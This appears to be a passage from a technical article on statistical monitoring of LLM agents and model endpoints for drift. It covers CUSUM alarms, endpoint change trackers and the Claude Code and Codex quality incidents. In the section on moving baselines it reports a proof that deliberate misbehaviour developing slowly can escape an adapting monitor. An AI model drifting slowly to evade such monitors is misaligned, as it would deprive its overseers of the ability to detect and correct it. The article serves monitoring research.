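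An SPRT stops once it accepts or rejects a version, so it can't replace a permanent monitor. It accepts 10% of versions that have doubled the failure rate, and it can't detect an unannounced change by a supplier a month later. The team can switch to CUSUM once it has accepted the new version.

### Alarms within a run

Some agents work for hours on one task, so an alarm during the run could save time or even prevent the task from failing. For such an alarm, the observations are the agent's steps, and the change point is the step at which the run goes wrong. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this approach on 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all weaker than the best current models.

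Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. A small network predicts the next step's output, the model's uncertainty and details of the action, such as which tool the agent uses. CUSUM adds up the prediction errors separately for these three kinds of data, after subtracting an allowance at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when any sum passes a threshold that 95% of healthy validation runs never reach. It needs about 0.2 milliseconds per step, far less time than having a judge check each one.

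Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures. Detection rates varied greatly between types of failure and between the nine collections of runs with real tools.

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors lead to more tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine collections |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
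| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| The agent receives the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor worked best on failures that changed the agent's behavior. An agent working from the wrong document can behave as usual and still produce a wrong answer. Adding measurements of the tool results raised the detection rate for such content failures from 28% to 59%, but a plausible wrong number still can't be detected without an outside reference.

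CUSUM also needs time to build up evidence. When at least nine steps remained after the failure began, its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a detector that looked at each step separately. When three or fewer steps remained, the advantage was only nine points. In a collection of runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and the monitor caught only about 5% of failures at its normal threshold.

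The monitor also depended heavily on the model that produced its calibration data. Dubey calibrated it on runs by Qwen 2.5 and then used it on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. The monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one only 53% of the time (chance is 50%) and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own runs, it ranked the failed run higher 89% of the time. A change of model is one of the main events a team wants to monitor, but it can make this monitor useless until the team collects new healthy runs.

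Two simple checks did better than the step monitor on the same runs. One uses the tool results to recalculate the total the agent reports, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. The step monitor caught 54% of failures, with false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Checking totals caught 60%, and both checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In that set, checking totals caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The checks suit tasks with a calculable answer or a known list of required calls, which many agent tasks don't have.

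Dubey also measured the accuracy of a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases, whereas an earlier simulation had assumed 90% and 2%. The judge and the monitor had different weaknesses. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent changed its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same collection.

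A team can also use such signals to help detect drift across runs, by measuring the share of runs that trigger an alarm. The table applies the measured accuracies to the running example, using the first-order formula and a threshold of 9.21. It assumes that the accuracies stay constant and hold for whole runs.

| Signal for each run | Share of runs flagged before and after the rise | Delay, in runs |
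|---|---|---|
| Both checks (96% caught, none false) | 4.8% and 9.6% | 470 |
| Check of totals alone (60% caught, none false) | 3% and 6% | 760 |
| Judge (55% caught, 5% false) | 7.5% and 10% | 2,240 |
| Step monitor (54% caught, 17% false) | 18.9% and 20.7% | 8,400 |

The check of totals and the step monitor catch similar shares of failures, but the monitor takes eleven times as long to detect drift because of its false alarms. The figures for the checks are optimistic, because the later test had only 64 healthy runs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, the check of totals would take about 1,900 runs to detect drift.

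An alarm during a run is more useful if the system can act on it. Dubey returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and told the agent which check had failed. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for simply retrying from the same step. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM at an even finer scale, to the words within one answer. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the start of an invented passage, while a detector that scored each token separately took 31. These delays exclude passages that the detectors missed.

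Accuracy can fall from turn to turn within a single run, such as a long conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether detectors catch this decline in conversations of 100 turns. The models kept track of changing information, such as stock in several warehouses, and answered one question per turn. When they worked from the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The decline began at once, so there was no period of stable accuracy from which to estimate a baseline.

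Şenol therefore also tested conversations in which the model received a correct summary of the current state at each turn. Accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder at scheduled points. Şenol developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns for Llama 3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3.

The design of the rules was partly at fault. They used 20-turn averages and ignored the first 20 of these, so they couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction caught 14 and 15 of the 18 changes but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations.

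The larger problem is that one conversation contains too little evidence. In Şenol's simulations, where accuracy was 80% before the change, it had to fall by about 50 percentage points for a single conversation to give an 80% chance of detection, but the changes in the experiment were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. A rise in failures from 5% to 10% is a change of only 5 points, so a team has to combine evidence from many runs to detect it.

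Signals that didn't require the right answers could not replace measuring accuracy. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure, so a monitor that tracks consistency would show an improvement.

### Baselines that move

A healthy agent may change because it learns. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, and agents that didn't replace old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on them, the same as guessing. The agents therefore had to learn, but a control chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms when they did. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 time points raised few alarms.

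Once all 200 points in the recalculated baseline come from after a change, the chart compares the new behaviour with itself and is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the change. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM with such a baseline has the same problem, and they prove that deliberate misbehaviour can escape an adapting monitor if it develops slowly enough.

Ordinary decline can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% over 50 days, by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the team recalculates the baseline from the previous seven days. The data in this baseline are on average four days old, so the current rate is never more than 0.4 points above it. A CUSUM designed to detect a five-point rise would almost never raise an alarm. If the baseline were fixed at 5%, the CUSUM's total would begin to climb steadily after about 22 days, when the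 failure rate passed 7.2%.

A sudden change can also go undetected if labels are scarce. With labels on 5% of runs and a threshold of 9.21, CUSUM takes about nine days to detect a jump to 10%. A seven-day baseline would absorb the change before then.

The chart in this experiment tracked how similar the agents' answers were over time, not how often the agents failed. Learning should change an agent's behaviour without increasing its failure rate. A team can therefore let the behaviour baseline adapt but keep the failure baseline fixed unless it explicitly decides to change it, for example after taking on harder tasks.

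### Agents that recover before the alarm

A model that keeps learning can also recover from a rise in errors before a detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this with an adaptive random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that keep learning from new data. They suddenly changed which answers were correct and used a CUSUM to monitor the classifier's errors.

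Detection became more likely as the size of the change increased, then less likely for the largest changes. At a medium threshold, the CUSUM caught none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, 92% of those that raised it by 33 points, and only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. After the largest changes, the classifier adapted so quickly that errors were back to normal before the CUSUM's total reached the threshold. A much lower threshold caught most of the changes, but it would cause too many false alarms for a classifier that already makes some errors.

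Turning off the adaptation made every large change detectable, because the errors then continued. But after the most severe change, accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower than with adaptation, which is too large a loss to justify for better monitoring.

Minato and colleagues tested classifiers, not language-model agents, but an agent that stores lessons from its failures or switches to a backup tool could have the same effect. If the failure rate rises to 10% and the agent finds a way around the problem after 200 runs, the CUSUM total gains about 4.1 on average, less than half of a 9.21 threshold, and then falls again. Only about ten more runs fail than usual, and a temporary rise isn't drift in the sense used here, so the missed alarm matters little. It matters more if the agent's solution is slow or expensive, or if the team needs to know that a tool has broken. The team could see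 this directly in a log of when the agent adapts, without waiting for errors to accumulate.

### Alarms about harmless changes

A monitor of behaviour can also react to harmless changes. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how often this happens. Coding agents wrote programs to carry out a task without further help, such as playing an arcade game or adjusting the capacity of an online service. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by making the divers that a submarine had to rescue swim away from it. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

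The experiment compared a general monitor with a simple outcome rule. The general monitor learned the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary episodes and raised an alarm when new values fell outside it. The outcome rule raised an alarm when the number of successes in an episode fell below half the usual average.

| Task | Failures missed by the general monitor | Failures missed by the outcome rule | Working programs flagged by the general monitor | Working programs flagged by the outcome rule |
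|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 5% | 7% | 69% | 11% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 18% | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| Service capacity | 0% | 8% | 52% | 0% |

The last two columns cover programs that kept working after the environment had changed. In unchanged environments, the general monitor raised alarms in at most 3% of episodes, so it was good at detecting change but poor at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. The outcome rule was almost as sensitive and far more selective, partly because it closely resembles the experiment's definition of failure. It would be useless for the running example, in which the share of successful runs falls only from 95% to 90%. The tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas serve the same purpose for smaller changes like this one.

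The same distinction applies to the behavioural fingerprints in AgentAssay, which summarise how an agent uses its tools and reasons through a task. Bhardwaj reports that these fingerprints detected 86% of changes in tests where pass/fail results detected none. A changed fingerprint can be an early warning of failures, but it can also come from an update after which the agent reaches the same result through different steps.

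Harmless alarms matter more when responding to them takes more resources. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of the service-capacity programs in which each alarm could call an agent to repair the program. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of deployments, while the checks that the agents had written into their own programs did so in 42%. Even if each call was counted as the loss of a full day of successful work, the general monitor gave the better overall result, because the programs' own checks missed many failures. It lost this advantage only when a call was counted as the loss of more than 3.7 days of work.

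Monitoring outcomes is impossible when a program has no way to check whether it succeeded. This was the case in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the programs compiled a daily report. The general monitor missed 61% of failures and flagged 40% of the programs that still worked. The checks that the coding agent Codex wrote under the standard instructions missed 89% of failures, and 95% when the researchers repeated the test with 16 new programs. When the instructions for another 16 programs explained that these checks were the only way to call the agent back, Codex wrote checks that compared answers from different parts of the apps. Those checks missed no failures and flagged 9% of working programs. Checks written by three open models that received the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

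## Observation of live services: silent model changes and quality incidents

Often nobody knows when an agent in a live service changed, unlike in an experiment, where researchers make the change themselves. Most of the evidence on live services comes from outsiders who query models at regular intervals and from companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

### Tracking models from outside

Most agents reach their model through an endpoint, a network address where a provider serves it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to changing models in 2023, when they found that the behaviour of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed greatly over several months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this comparison took thousands of queries and used versions that were publicly known to be different. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four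 times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues' own method costs far less. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests. A lasting shift in the average values means that the model, or the software or hardware that runs it, has changed.

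The researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared the average log probabilities over each window of 24 readings with those over the previous 24. They flagged a change if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

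This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had no ground truth to confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

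The false-alarm rate was low. The researchers tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so even if all 37 alarms were false, each endpoint would have had a false alarm about once every 10,000 hours. The number of missed changes is unknown. Because the rule compares neighbouring days, it might never detect a provider moving traffic to a new model over several weeks.

In controlled tests on small open models, the same statistic could often detect a single step of further training. The rule used on live services has a much higher threshold, so it is less sensitive. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

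*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects model changes from only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, a model should always write the most probable token. Most prompts have one clear favorite, so a small change to the model doesn't affect the output. But tiny numerical differences between requests can decide the output for a border input, so the same prompt gives different tokens on different requests. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

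To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five of the prompts three times each and compares the answers with the reference. One prompt would be weak evidence, because an evenly balanced tie gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If nothing has changed, all five prompts each repeat a single token in only about one check in 1,000.

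Hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year on the inexpensive endpoints in the study, and the initial search cost less than half a cent. At GPT-4.1 prices, the checks would cost about $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative cost $67 to reach similar accuracy. In a separate survey, 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one border input.

Over 23 days of daily checks, the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may have been similar replacements. The rule required four days of results on each side of a change, so it was better suited to retrospective study than to early warning.

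In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare longer samples of text. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the answers to numerical vectors, which together form a fingerprint. A permutation test compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, and e-values accumulate the evidence over time. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

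In controlled tests, the monitor detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, the provider Parasail confirmed that one flagged change was a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed. Nearly every fingerprint of one model from another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm, which suggests constant variation rather than a series of separate updates.

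Leshin and colleagues don't report the monitor's false-alarm rate over long periods. All comparisons before an alarm use the same baseline fingerprint, so an unusual baseline can cause false alarms, just as an inaccurate calibration set can.

All three methods detect changes in the model, not declines in the agent's performance. Parasail's new hardware may have had no effect on whether tasks succeeded. In one of the log-probability alarms, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. A team can use such an alarm to estimate the date of an unannounced update, then test the agent as it would after an announced one. But a stable endpoint doesn't show that the agent is working, because the agent also includes the prompt, tools and surrounding software.

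### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 days |
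| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 days |
| Instruction to write shorter text | April 16 to April 20 | 4 days |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced waiting. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

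The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour of inactivity by deleting old reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working but no longer had its reasons for choosing its approach, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

The third change was a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task required more detail, final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

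Anthropic says its API, which other companies use to reach its models, was unaffected. An endpoint tracker that queried the API would therefore have detected no problem.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that many staff were using different builds from the public one.

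The overlapping dates would also have complicated sequential monitoring. The agent's error rate may have changed six times between March 4 and April 20, as each problem began and ended. A CUSUM designed to detect a single lasting rise could have lost accumulated evidence during the six days between the second fix and the start of the third problem.

The table shows how long each change lasted before it was reversed, so its figures don't measure detection delay or how long a statistical monitor would have taken. Anthropic knew the date of the first change and expected some loss of quality, so it spent most of the 34 days deciding whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Finding and confirming the cause of the deletion bug took more than a week, but the post doesn't give the date when evidence of that bug first appeared. The word limits lasted only four days partly because an investigation was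 already under way.

Anthropic responded mainly by changing how it tests and releases updates. More of its staff will use the exact public build, and it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that could reduce a model's intelligence will have a waiting period and a gradual rollout. A gradual rollout lets a company compare users on the old and new versions at the same time, so a general change in users' mood or tasks affects both groups.

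The company is also improving its automated code review. When it tested the review tool on the code that had introduced the deletion bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. Better review could prevent a similar fault from reaching users, but it wouldn't help with the word limits, which worked as written.

### How many runs a monitor would have needed

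The post doesn't name the evaluation behind the 3% drop, give the starting score or state whether 3% means percentage points, so any calculation has to assume a baseline.

Suppose the agent fails 30% of the runs in a test suite and the failure rate rises to 33%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then

D = 0.33 log(0.33/0.30) + 0.67 log(0.67/0.70) = 0.0021 per run.

For an ARL of 10,000 runs, the first-order formula gives a detection delay of about 4,400 runs (9.21/0.0021). Calibrating the threshold so that the actual ARL is 10,000 would reduce the delay to about 1,100 runs. The table gives both figures for other interpretations of the 3% drop.

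| Failure rate before and after | First-order delay, in runs | Delay with a calibrated threshold, in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | 2,000 | 600 |
| 30% and 32.1% (pass rate falls by 3% of its value) | 8,900 | 1,600 |
| 30% and 33% | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 50% and 53% | 5,100 | 1,200 |

A suite of 50 tasks a day would take 88 days to complete 4,400 runs and 22 days to complete 1,100. The word limits were in effect for four days, long enough for only 200 runs. To detect them in that time, Anthropic would have needed about 1,100 runs a day with the first-order threshold, or about 275 with the calibrated one. A company of its size could run that many, but they would reveal the change only if the suite included the affected kind of task. The evaluations Anthropic ran before release showed no drop, and if the limits had no effect on those tasks, more runs would not have helped.

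Cache misses might have revealed the deletion bug sooner than the failure rate. The bug made each affected request miss the cache, a store of recently processed text that reduces the computation needed for repeated requests. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A sharp rise in cache misses among resumed sessions would have been visible without labels and would have pointed directly to the faulty component.

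### Earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had a different kind of incident in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults in the systems serving the company's models caused what at first looked like normal variation. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the dates of two bugs. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more affected from August 29. The other affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5.

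Chauvin and colleagues report that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak, and they cite the incident as a reason for outside monitoring. Unlike the later Claude Code changes, these bugs affected the model's output, so an endpoint tracker could in principle have caught them. But a tracker that sends 15 queries a day would encounter a fault affecting 1% of requests only about once a week. Customers also couldn't have monitored the affected requests separately, because they couldn't see which requests went to faulty servers. Even Anthropic took time to establish how far the problem reached, adding another affected model to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12.

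OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the Codex team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had given immediate evidence of a problem. The team nevertheless found several smaller causes:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
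- More sessions were using compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with a summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction.
- A bug in how the system chose tokens sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

An overall error rate is almost useless for detecting a fault as rare as the language bug. In the running example, even if the bug affected 0.25% of runs and made every affected run fail, the failure rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.24%. By the first-order formula, detection would take about 157,000 runs, or more than five months. If the team instead counted answers that switch languages, and this normally happened in 1 run in 10,000, detection would take about 1,500 runs, or a day and a half. However, someone must think of the symptom first. OpenAI learned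 of the language switching from users' reports, after making it possible to trace each report to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

Part of the change in Codex came from users connecting it to more tools, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups. This resembles the earlier case of an agent whose overall error rate rises because it receives more hard tasks.

The investigation also missed a fault that Fitch, an outside developer, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure that reached users on October 1, 2025 removed certain settings from the environment in which Codex ran other programs. On some computers, those programs could no longer find fast numerical libraries or the graphics processor, and silently used slower alternatives. Fitch measured an elevenfold slowdown in one test and reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some graphics-processor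 work. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected release.

A pass/fail monitor could easily have missed this, because a slow program can still produce the right result and would register as a failure only when a task ran out of time. Average running time might not have revealed the problem either, since it affected only users with particular setups.

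### Daily trackers of coding agents

Several third parties now run coding agents on public tests every day and publish the results. Unlike endpoint trackers, these projects measure whether the agent completes tasks. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the Marginlab tracker runs Claude Code directly on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of software engineering problems. It publishes the change in pass rate needed for significance at the 5% level.

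| Number of runs | Roughly equal to | Change needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | one day | 13.8 |
| 350 | one week | 4.8 |
| 1,400 | four weeks | 2.3 |

A three-point drop would therefore be too small to stand out in a day or a week. It would usually be visible over four weeks, but only if it lasted for most of them. The thresholds also apply to a single test, so anyone who checks the tracker every day should expect regular false alarms.

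In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code passed about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, while Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three releases. Brown also describes a recent decline in Claude Code, but the main evidence is the latest day's rate of 52%. If that day's sample was 50 tasks, the 13-point fall from 65% would be just below Marginlab's daily threshold. Brown sells a service for switching between models, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they drift.

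Brown sets a new baseline for each version. This shows later changes within that version but can hide a release that is worse from its first day, so teams still need to compare the new version directly with the old one.

### Fixed test suites and live traffic

Unlike live traffic, a fixed suite comes with tests, so labels are available at once, and changes in users' requests can't affect the score. Repeating the same tasks also reduces noise. Suppose an agent runs a suite of 50 tasks once a day, and always passes 30, always fails 10 and passes the other 10 half the time. It averages 15 failures a day (30%), with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the suite instead drew 50 new tasks each day from a large pool with the same overall failure rate, the standard deviation would be about 3.2. The repeated suite would need about a quarter as many runs for the same precision.

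A test suite detects only the faults its tasks trigger. To catch the Claude Code deletion bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it, but most coding benchmarks start a fresh session for each task. Codex's library fault appeared only on particular setups, and test machines tend to have clean, standard ones.

Solutions to public tasks can also enter a new model's training data and raise its score without making it better at other work. Some public tasks may also be faulty. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* reports that OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, found 30% of the tasks broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. If each broken task gave the same verdict regardless of the agent's work, a three-percentage-point rise in the failure rate on the other tasks would appear as a rise of only 2.1 points overall.

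Live traffic includes the long sessions, unusual computers and new kinds of requests that a test suite omits. Its weakness is that users change too. They may bring harder tasks, learn to work around a fault or leave. Complaints can also increase because a problem has become a popular topic. The table applies these differences to the incidents.

| Problem | Fixed test suite | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
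| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Can measure it if the tests use the default settings | Mixes it with users' own choices of effort |
| Deleted reasoning after an idle hour | Misses it unless a test resumes an idle session | Shows it most clearly in resumed sessions |
| Word limits in Claude Code | Missed by the first set of tests, found by a broader one | Contains the affected tasks, but needs many labels |
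| Language switching in Codex | Would meet it about once in eight days at 50 runs a day | Shows it quickly if someone counts this symptom |
| Slow libraries in Codex | Misses it on a standard test machine | Shows longer running times on affected computers |
| More complex user setups | Does not change with them | May show more failures although the agent is the same |

Records of live sessions can also reveal changes in how an agent works. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the causes Anthropic later identified, although its postmortem does not confirm every finding.

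Such measurements depend on what the software records. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one update had hidden the model's thinking from the interface without reducing it. A monitor that measured visible reasoning would have shown a steep fall after that update, even if the agent was reasoning as much as before. Pass rates don't depend on what the interface displays, so they would have been a useful check on this part of the audit.

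Some changes don't affect pass rates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit grew gradually from one model generation to the next, and no drop in evaluation scores drew attention to it. A single mention was harmless, and an answer containing one could still be correct.
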